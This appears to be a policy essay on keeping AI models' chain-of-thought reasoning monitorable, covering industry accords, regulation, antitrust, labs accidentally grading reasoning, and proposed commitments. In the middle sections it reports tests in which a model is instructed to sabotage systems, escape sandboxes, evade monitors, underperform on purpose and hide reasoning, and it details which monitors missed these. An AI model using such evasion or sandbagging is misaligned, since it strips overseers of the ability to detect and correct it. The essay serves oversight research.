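The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's terms, that possibility is the threat that is supposed to hold the companies to their commitments. The threat is weak, because Trump opposes federal legislation and said on the day of the signing that he would never stifle the technology's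 growth. By contrast, when the Biden administration collected voluntary commitments in 2023, it described them as steps to take while it moved "urgently on regulatory action" (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump set up to oversee AI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

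These dates are an improvement, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the whole arrangement is still voluntary. No date applies to the audit itself, so a company can hire an auditor in December and have no findings to show a year later. Each company hires its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so the food companies' early experience with "better-for-you" is a fair guide to the first versions. A developer could include a minimum monitorability score in its January standards, but nothing in the published list requires one.

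*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the task force will now deal with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. If so, the association that recommended monitorable designs "all else equal" has become the government's main channel to the industry and could put those designs on the agenda.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the accord more favorably. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, with some questions unanswered. One can agree and still count legible reasoning among those questions.

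### The government's other powers

The government gives the companies better reasons to be careful than the accord does, because losing their best product for even a few weeks would cost them far more than expulsion from a trade association. In June 2026 it put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6.

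In principle the government could do the same to a model whose reasoning nobody can read, but a company can't plan around such a power because it can't tell what would trigger it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that in August the administration agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing new models and chose not to publish it. The public therefore doesn't know which models it covers or where the thresholds are, and customers and rivals can't tell whether monitorability is one of the criteria.

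The task force has also made explicit threats. In October its leaders warned that they would not tolerate slow notification of incidents or inadequate fixes from companies, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its vice chairs is building a system for companies to report hacks and other failures. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It has asked for a report on the risks, covering "model control and accountability", which could easily include monitorability. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

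Short and Toffel's results suggest that the reporting system will do more good than the warnings, as long as it covers all the companies and somebody checks the reports. It would still miss the problem that matters most here, because a model can become harder to read without hacking anything, and the developer would then have no incident to report.

Prosecutors may give developers another reason to be careful. On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance on how it will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance matters only once prosecutors are already investigating a crime, but at that point a company that had promised to read its agents' reasoning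 and then stopped would need to explain why.

The Federal Trade Commission has a more direct route, because it can treat a broken public promise as deceiving consumers. It brought such a case over Facebook's privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. But the promise has to be specific enough to break, and "as monitorable as possible" probably isn't. Duball points out that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the commission.

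### A regulator run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may allow the industry to set up such a body.

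Like Responsible Care, FINRA is a private body that its industry pays for, but federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and a firm can't escape punishment by resigning because it needs membership to do business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals, so the biggest members can't quietly block a punishment.

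An AI body with those powers could enforce promises to keep reasoning legible. It could set a common test of monitorability with a minimum score, and bar developers from selling models that fail. Unless the law made membership compulsory, the body would be another trade association, and OpenAI or Google could leave whenever it ruled against them. The first thing to check in the proposal is therefore whether membership is compulsory.

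FINRA writes its rules for firms that sell to the public. A similar AI body that tested only models awaiting release would miss the ones a developer uses internally, which may be its most capable.

### The FRONTIER Act

OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to bring outside evaluators into their development process. Evaluators working inside a company could tell whether it was grading the chain of thought, which tests of a finished model can't reliably show.

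But access alone wouldn't make the promise enforceable. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators also need measurement standards, ways to report failed checks, and rules that force companies to fix the problems they find. If Congress required the evaluators but set no standard for legible reasoning, an evaluator could report that a model's reasoning had become unreadable and the developer could release the model anyway.

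A company might ask for a rule that binds it because the rule would also bind its rivals. By the earlier calculation, a developer that already makes sacrifices to keep its models monitorable is better off if its rivals have to make them too.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is the American law that comes closest to enforcing a promise about reasoning. It requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

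SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding, so a developer that wrote a monitorability promise into its framework would break the law by ignoring it, even though the act doesn't require anyone to keep reasoning legible. The same promise in a blog post or a system card would have much weaker legal backing, mainly from the act's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The act also protects certain employees who report violations, and they are the people most likely to notice a broken monitorability promise.

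The law has two weaknesses. First, a company can legally drop the promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That is still better than the silent changes Stelling and colleagues complained about. Second, the penalty is too small. The cheating company in the invented example gained $300 million a quarter, so it would earn back a $1 million fine in a little over seven hours. Congress may also override state laws like this one, as some of its members have already tried to do.

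### What Europe asks developers to report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Companies that follow the safety chapter send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The report has to describe changes that might make safety measures less effective, and the code's example is a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) observes that the 2025 position paper asked for reports on monitorability, and that under the code these reports go to a regulator.

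So in Europe a developer has to disclose a decline but doesn't have to prevent one. The disclosure requirement would still have some force, because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act's rules on general-purpose models. For a company with $30 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $900 million, which is more than the $650 million penalty that deterred cheating in the invented example. A developer would be foolish to risk that fine by hiding a change it could have reported.

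The reports mostly stay confidential, however, so rivals and customers don't learn of a decline any sooner. They also concern models that companies put on the European market, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research in California may never appear in one.

### When an agreement between rivals breaks the law

If the developers lose patience with governments and agree among themselves not to build models with latent reasoning, they might be breaking competition law. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times the damage. Customers could argue that looped models would have been cheaper and that the companies conspired to keep them off the market.

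Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978, holding that companies can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument that competing on cost will lead some AI company to give up legible reasoning sounds uncomfortably similar.

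Agreements about technology can also break competition law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. A court might well care that an AI agreement would hold back a riskier technology rather than a safer one. But the Commission objected to rivals agreeing on how far to develop a product, and the AI companies would be doing the same.

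The risk grows with the monitorability tax. An agreement to keep reasoning legible hardly affects prices if legibility costs almost nothing, so a court has little to object to. But if legibility doubles the cost of running a model, the companies need the agreement badly and their customers have a real complaint. The same problem arises with the developers' proposals for slowing down, which also depend on collaboration between them, as Huamani and Chan of the Associated Press note.

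Some arrangements are much safer than others:

- **Each company decides for itself.** A developer can promise to keep its own models legible and say so publicly. The danger begins when it settles with its rivals what they will all do.
- **The companies agree on a test and leave the design alone.** A shared measure of monitorability helps customers compare products, which is good for competition. A developer could then use a looped model if it passed.
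- **An open standards body writes the rule.** Courts usually accept technical standards if the procedure is fair. They are harder on rigged ones. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a verdict stand against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped to pack a standards meeting with about 230 recruits, in order to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code.
- **An outsider handles the secrets.** If developers send details of their designs to an independent evaluator, they don't have to show them to each other.

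Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. A favorable letter would remove much of the worry, but it wouldn't stop a state or a customer from suing.

The White House accord is not a substitute for any of this, because a president's signature on a statement of good intentions probably wouldn't give companies immunity from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to prop up petrol prices, even though they argued that federal officials had known about it and approved. Congress could grant an exemption, or create a body that a federal agency supervises closely. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange fix its members' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because the Securities and Exchange Commission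 had the power to review them.

American courts almost always protect rivals that lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Developers that fear they can't lawfully agree to keep reasoning legible can still jointly ask Congress to require it.

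## How the norm of legible reasoning has fared since 2025

Since the position paper of July 2025, AI developers have had an informal norm with two main parts: developers shouldn't grade the chain of thought in training, and they shouldn't build models that do most of their reasoning without writing it down. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted accidentally grading the chain of thought, and critics accused OpenAI of deliberately breaking the second part of the norm.

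### Grading by accident

In April 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model more capable than any it then sold to the public. In it, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The error affected office work, tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the code included a second model that scores responses, so reasoning that looked bad could have lowered Mythos Preview's reward. The same error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were already on sale.

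Anthropic doesn't know how much harm this did, but thinks the error plausibly made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never managed this when they wrote long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview did about 3.8% of the time. More reassuringly, paraphrasing the model's reasoning didn't make it worse at mathematics, so it probably wasn't relying on a private code there.

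Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier errors by Anthropic. A separate fault had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid doing so.

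Redwood suggests that someone could have caught the largest error by reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received. That error affected 8% of episodes, so a reader of 100 random ones would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood guesses that a fairly reliable process for finding such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. It also points out that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models didn't depend much on reading their reasoning, so protecting the reasoning wasn't a top priority.

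OpenAI had also made this mistake, even though Redwood had praised the company for apparently avoiding it. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that a new automated scan had found graded reasoning in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, although it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading reasoning and promised better safeguards. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra worry the incident would otherwise have caused.

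To their credit, both companies published faults that outsiders would have struggled to find. But they found these faults only after releasing some of the affected models, which shows that a company can break the rule for several models in a row while sincerely believing it is following it.

### The row over GPT-6 Astra

Just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model used recurrent depth. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exist in the AI industry". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He expected Astra still needed its chain of thought for hard problems, and worried more that OpenAI would extend the technique until its models needed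 hardly any text.

Nobody had written the red line down. Korbak et al. and the Frontier Model Forum had offered only soft advice about such designs. Adler was describing a limit that many researchers believed the companies had accepted. Norms often work this way, but it meant that the two sides had no written rule to settle their argument.

OpenAI's Pachocki replied within hours. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This satisfied some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, now thought the change was minor, though he urged companies to go no further. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the figure. The policy analyst Dean Ball compared the dispute to arguing online about a public company's finances instead of reading its audited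 accounts.

### What the tests of Astra found

OpenAI's tests gave critics better grounds for worry than the leak had. Gizmodo reported that the company acknowledged in the system card "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

Much of the decrease came from Astra writing less. When nobody had asked it to hide anything, it produced shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often left them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, the gap mostly closed on several tests but remained on two. In one of those two, the researchers added a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the patient.

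Astra can also control what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI measures this by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so it is fairest to compare chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is roughly a word), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, the problem was to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse", and the instruction was to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought, then answered correctly.

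Only six months earlier, OpenAI had presented models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for monitoring. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found across 12 models that better control didn't always come with worse monitoring, and that the relationship depended on the task. A model's control over its reasoning is best read as a warning of what it could do if it had a reason to hide something.

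The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release and saw the same trend. Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 93% of the time and Sol 48%. The institute also estimated the difficulty of the mathematics problems each model could solve half the time without writing out any reasoning. Measured by how long a person would take, the estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The news report cited earlier gave somewhat different figures, but both sets amount to roughly a seven- to ninefold increase. The institute warned that Astra's result may be too high because the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

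The institute could still follow most of Astra's raw reasoning, although it was compressed and contained more unclear phrases than before. It had more trouble with the summaries that outsiders normally receive, up to 80% of which were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

### Which monitors still worked

OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave and avoid detection, to see what its monitors would miss. These tests measure what the model can do when instructed to misbehave, which may be very different from what it does in normal use.

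| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that also saw the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems | Missed far more than with Sol | A specialised monitor missed almost nothing |
| Escape a restricted environment | Missed some escapes, mostly when Astra reasoned briefly | Missed none |
| Attack a decoy server, knowing that a monitor was present | Missed many attacks | Missed none |
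| Do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge | Caught under 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol | The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitor caught almost nothing, for either model |

Monitors with access to everything still caught nearly all the obvious sabotage. OpenAI's regular monitoring system did worse than the specialised one in the sabotage test because it sometimes didn't rate an incident as urgent enough to page the security team.

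The last row of the table is the most worrying. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model can't answer correctly or is failing on purpose, so seeing its actions doesn't help much. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that could fail them on purpose might get weaker safeguards than it needs.

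OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide long reasoning inside innocent text. It gave the model coding jobs, each with a secret mathematics problem that would take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of these problems, but a monitor with a full view caught it every time. OpenAI infers that evasion is probably limited to tasks that need little or no written reasoning. This is the best evidence in the card that reading the chain of thought is still worthwhile. That limit is shifting, however, because the range of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning has grown so much. A harmful task might also need a lot of reasoning, only a small part of which would look suspicious.

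OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing mainly that Astra was better behaved than Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from its own staff's work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a model that reveals less may also receive fewer flags. Astra was also more likely to respect security limits in other tests, not all of which have this weakness. Still, seeing inside a model is one way a company can establish that it is well behaved, so the less the company can see, the more it has to rely on trust.

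### Why did Astra become harder to monitor?

Many people blamed recurrent depth for Astra's decline in monitorability. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That statement doesn't cover Astra's ability to solve problems without writing, which looping would be expected to improve. The small looped models described earlier offer some support for OpenAI. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of loops, the models wrote about as much as before on most tasks, and changes in monitorability didn't track changes in the length of the reasoning. Astra looks different because its decline came largely from writing less. But those models are much smaller than Astra, and only OpenAI could train a similar model without loops to compare.

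General progress explains more of the decline in monitorability. Pachocki and colleagues found that better initial training lets models do more reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI also reports that recent models' control over their reasoning has risen along with this ability. If general progress is the cause, monitorability will keep falling as models improve, whatever their design. This would be the worst explanation to confirm, because no company could avoid the problem just by behaving well.

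But it doesn't fit all the evidence. Reinforcement learning had done little harm to monitorability in OpenAI's earlier tests, and in March 2026 the company reported that models' control over their reasoning fell quickly with further training after the initial stage. Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning. A smarter starting model could respond differently to the same training, but the training itself may also have changed.

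One possible cause is indirect pressure. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) points out that models now mix their reasoning with using tools and talking to people and other AI systems. Developers have to grade many of those interactions, so it is getting harder to keep the ungraded reasoning separate. He gives two other reasons for the decline: models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without any.

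Redwood's Greenblatt has a similar explanation for Anthropic's models. He guesses that they put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents aren't the main reason. The models don't distinguish sharply between thinking and answering, and sometimes think in the answer, so training on graded answers also changes the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* adds that badly designed rewards can make reasoning harder to monitor, even if the developer never grades the reasoning.

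Training data could matter too. The internet text that models learn from now contains a great deal of discussion about reading their reasoning. Developers also reuse old models' output. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones. The oldest of these had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Such a habit could therefore survive for years after a company stopped rewarding it. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect.

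OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant extent. It was wrong about this for earlier models, but it now scans for the mistake. On the present evidence, better initial training probably accounts for most of Astra's reduced need to write out its reasoning, with a small contribution from recurrent depth. Something in the later training probably accounts for much of its increased control over what it writes, which OpenAI was still investigating when it published the card.

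### Following the rule without keeping reasoning legible

OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking and found no clear loss of monitorability, but monitorability fell substantially with Astra, for which the company apparently followed the rule against grading reasoning. The rule is still worth having, because Baker and colleagues' experiment showed that strong grading can badly mislead a developer. But a company can truthfully report that it has never graded a chain of thought even when its new model's reasoning is much less monitorable than its predecessor's.

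This also makes blame harder to assign. Others can criticise a developer for choosing to switch to latent reasoning. But if reasoning becomes less informative because the model got better at predicting text, which is what every developer is trying to achieve, they can criticise only the decision to release the model or use it internally.

OpenAI seems to recognise this. In the Astra card it promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This is stronger than a promise to keep reasoning "as monitorable as possible", because it implies a point at which the company would stop, but the card doesn't give the limit. OpenAI also says there that it need not preserve monitorability through the chain of thought and could use other methods, such as reading a model's internal numbers.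 That may be sensible, but it would let OpenAI keep its promise after the written reasoning had stopped being useful.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Astra's successor

Anthropic had never trusted written reasoning as much. It said in its April report that it had little confidence that any leading model's reasoning gives a complete and accurate picture of how the model thinks. Its own tests supported this doubt. In about 29% of test transcripts, tools that examine a model's internal workings found signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but had not written so, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

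Anthropic instead made the more modest claim that if a topic doesn't appear in the text, the model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it. The company still relies on that claim. In its August risk report, it argued that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, partly because they are bad at reasoning without writing it out. thezvi notes that several of the report's other conclusions would fail if this one did. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has since raised concerns about monitorability in its Mythos-class models.

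Google DeepMind disclosed a milder problem. Davies and Bearman quote the company as finding its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging compared to past models" to monitor, though its reasoning remained "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". The three companies use different tests, so their statements can't establish whose models have declined most. But all three reported difficulties in the same year, and only OpenAI's model reportedly used recurrent depth, which is a further reason to doubt that looping is the main cause.

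OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* quotes passages from the system card reporting that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests and, on some of them, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

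In December the UK institute described the same trend across the leading models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It found that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. When researchers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models also more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions than older models did. Such a monitor had done better with Astra than with Sol on OpenAI's ordinary tests, but the institute's result means that watching actions may be a less dependable substitute for reading a model's reasoning than those tests suggest. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

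### Did the norm fail?

The case that the norm failed is straightforward. It existed to keep reasoning useful for catching misbehaviour, and within 14 months of the position paper a leading developer released a model whose reasoning was much less useful for that. The pressures meant to prevent this mostly worked as intended until the release, but had no effect on the release itself. OpenAI disclosed the decline in detail. Critics objected loudly, and Davies and Bearman note that Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Sam Altman for an assessment of the risks. Outside testers found warning signs before the launch, but they had little time, couldn't complete their tests of Astra as an agent, and had no power to delay the launch. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough by itself.

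However, it is hard to say that OpenAI broke the norm, which is part of the problem. OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability, published the results and decided to go ahead, and the position paper allowed all three.

A defender of the norm can reply that it limited the damage. OpenAI says it limited its use of looping to protect the chain of thought. It also has no plans to offer customers a version of Astra that answers without reasoning, which would leave monitors with only the model's actions to check. The quick reaction to the leak may have discouraged other companies from treating recurrent depth as acceptable, and Pachocki clearly thought a misunderstanding could start a race. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's lead author, who now works at OpenAI, publicly called for developers to commit to not training frontier models that reason mainly without text. It is more awkward for a company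 to train such models when its own employees openly oppose them.

Outsiders can't tell how much difference this made, because they can't know what OpenAI would have done otherwise. It may have had technical reasons to limit looping, since models with many loops can be hard to train. But the company published results that embarrassed it and paid for monitors it could have skipped, so the norm probably had some effect on its choices.

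The norm seems to have influenced decisions that engineers make deliberately and that colleagues would notice, such as how many loops to use or whether to grade the reasoning. It did little to prevent losses of legibility that were a side effect of improving the models. Pachocki doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. He argues in his essay that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wants "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI hasn't said where its own limit lies, so nobody outside the company can tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra came to it.

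## Write a commitment more likely to last

OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring degrade beyond a limit it hasn't named. Naming the limit would help, but a developer first has to decide whether its promise will cover how it trains its models, how it designs them, how well its monitors must work, or what it tells outsiders.

### Four forms of promise

| Form | Typical wording | What a breach looks like | When it shows | How to game it |
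|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of conduct | "We don't train on the chain of thought" | Code that lets the reasoning affect the reward | During training, to staff who look for it | Train the answers so hard that the reasoning changes too |
| Rule of design | "We build no model above a stated opaque serial depth" | A plan for a deeper model | Before training | Stay under the limit but let models exchange unreadable messages |
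| Required result | "We use no model that can get past our monitors" | A model in use that failed the test or never took it | After training | Choose easy tests, or retest until the model passes |
| Duty to disclose | "We publish our test results twice a year" | A missing, late or false report | On the due date if the report is missing; perhaps never if it is false | Publish only the flattering measures |

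Engineers can easily follow a rule of conduct because they control the code that calculates rewards. But they can also break it without knowing, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A flat ban on training on the chain of thought would also rule out some useful training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes one example, an extra stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways.

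A design rule gives the earliest warning, since a checker can calculate a model's depth before anyone trains it. But it covers only one cause of the problem. Pachocki and colleagues found that better initial training improves unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and data generated by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. A developer could do all of these without adding any depth. Redwood Research also warns that some ways for agents to share their internal numbers would add little depth, even though nobody could read the exchanges.

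A commitment that requires a result is broken whenever the result isn't achieved, whatever the cause. In the version Schulz (2025) proposes, the developer first shows that the model has no dangerous abilities without a chain of thought, and then that monitoring would detect any that the chain of thought adds. GPT-6 Astra would probably have failed a strict version of this, because it could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and OpenAI's monitors rarely detected this.

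The duty to disclose demands the least. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that most ways of protecting monitorability have trade-offs, but measuring it and using the measurements in decisions do not. The duty is also the weakest of the four, since a company can report a decline and continue as before. It works better if companies must publish several measures. Davies and Bearman point out that a developer that gamed its faithfulness scores but neglected detection would produce visibly inconsistent results.

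### Hubinger's proposal and the case for a rule of design

In summer 2026 two researchers argued in public about which form to choose. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a proposal on *evhub's Shortform*, his page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. He wanted companies to agree to use a model internally only if it can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any technique the company uses in practice, including reading the model's internal numbers. Testers would have to get the model to try its best, because the purpose is to learn whether it could fool the monitor, even if it wouldn't normally choose to.

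Hubinger started from the safety arguments in the companies' own risk reports, which rely most on the claim that models can't yet sabotage anything important without getting caught. That claim depends heavily on reading the chain of thought, and he sees this dependence as nearly the whole reason to worry about latent reasoning or training on the chain of thought. People who defend these methods mostly say they won't damage oversight. Hubinger argued that if the defenders are right, they should be able to show it in tests, and both sides could accept the same rule. A company whose model failed the tests could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor.

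Mikita Balesni, a co-author of the 2025 position paper, tentatively preferred this to having no commitment, but he thought a rule about how models are designed had important advantages. By the time a company can run the tests, its staff have put enormous effort into the model and have strong reasons to release it. They can dispute whether the testers pushed the model too hard, or claim that an improved monitor is now good enough. Balesni expected these disputes to recur with every new model and to end in favour of release. Undoing a design means paying for the training run again, so he thought companies would settle for something cheaper, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability.

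He also objected that tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour people already know to look for. Someone reading a model's reasoning can come across a problem that nobody thought to test for. A model could therefore pass every test even after most of that information had disappeared from its reasoning.

Hubinger replied that it is easier to remove a new design from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring.

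Balesni agreed that evidence would help but feared it would come too late. A new design might make little difference at first, yet cause unwritten reasoning to improve faster with each generation. Suppose today's models can do ten minutes' worth of reasoning without writing it down, and that this grows by 50% a generation with an ordinary design and 80% with a looped one. After one generation the figures are 15 and 18 minutes, and testers could easily attribute the gap to chance. After four generations they are 51 and 105 minutes, and a company using looping may depend on it too heavily to give it up. Balesni wanted to settle the matter before companies had invested much in such designs, and while there was political will to act.

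Astra's release supports both Balesni and Hubinger. OpenAI released the finished model despite worrying results, as Balesni would have predicted. But better initial training probably accounts for much of Astra's decline, and a limit on depth wouldn't have prevented that. Another reader of the exchange made a similar point in Hubinger's favour, arguing that ordinary progress will keep improving unwritten reasoning and that his rule would at least require monitoring to keep up.

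Balesni suggested combining the two rules. He also liked the idea of companies publishing how monitorable their internal models are, with an outsider vouching for the methods and results. Some tests are too unsettled to be the basis for deciding whether a company may use a model, but outsiders can still learn something from the results.

### A specimen commitment

The draft below uses all four forms, with illustrative numbers. Each company would sign separately with an outside body, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing with each other on what not to build. A developer could start by putting some of the clauses into the minimum internal standards due in January under the White House accord.

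> 1. Scope. This commitment covers every general-purpose model we train or use that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. It includes models that only our staff use, and groups of models that work together.

Food companies kept their pledge about advertising on children's programmes, but children still saw ads for the other brands elsewhere on television. An AI commitment that left out internal use would have a similar gap, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test. The six-month threshold comes from Redwood Research. Researchers could reasonably object that a commitment this broad would burden early experiments, including those that might discover a safe kind of latent reasoning.

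> 2. Training and design. We do not reward or punish a model for what its chain of thought says. We do not train a model with an opaque serial depth above 25,000, or let models exchange messages that people cannot read. Our auditor may approve exceptions in advance for test models that we keep isolated.

In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a penalised model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, which supports the rule on training. The depth limit is nearly 50% higher than 17,000, the most that Sheffield and colleagues give for any open-weight model that reasons in text. The limit is still arbitrary, because no study has found a depth at which monitoring stops working. A developer with a fully legible model at 26,000 could fairly object. The exception lets it make its case with a test model before spending heavily on the full one. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, whose proposal Davies and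 Bearman summarise, also want any developer that departs from the chain of thought to show that monitorability hasn't suffered.

> 3. Monitoring. Before anyone uses a model for real work, we test whether it can commit serious sabotage, or fail a safety test on purpose, without our normal monitors detecting it. We run at least 300 attempts at each kind of task. If the model succeeds even once, we do not use it until we have fixed the cause and repeated the test. We give the auditor the results of every round.

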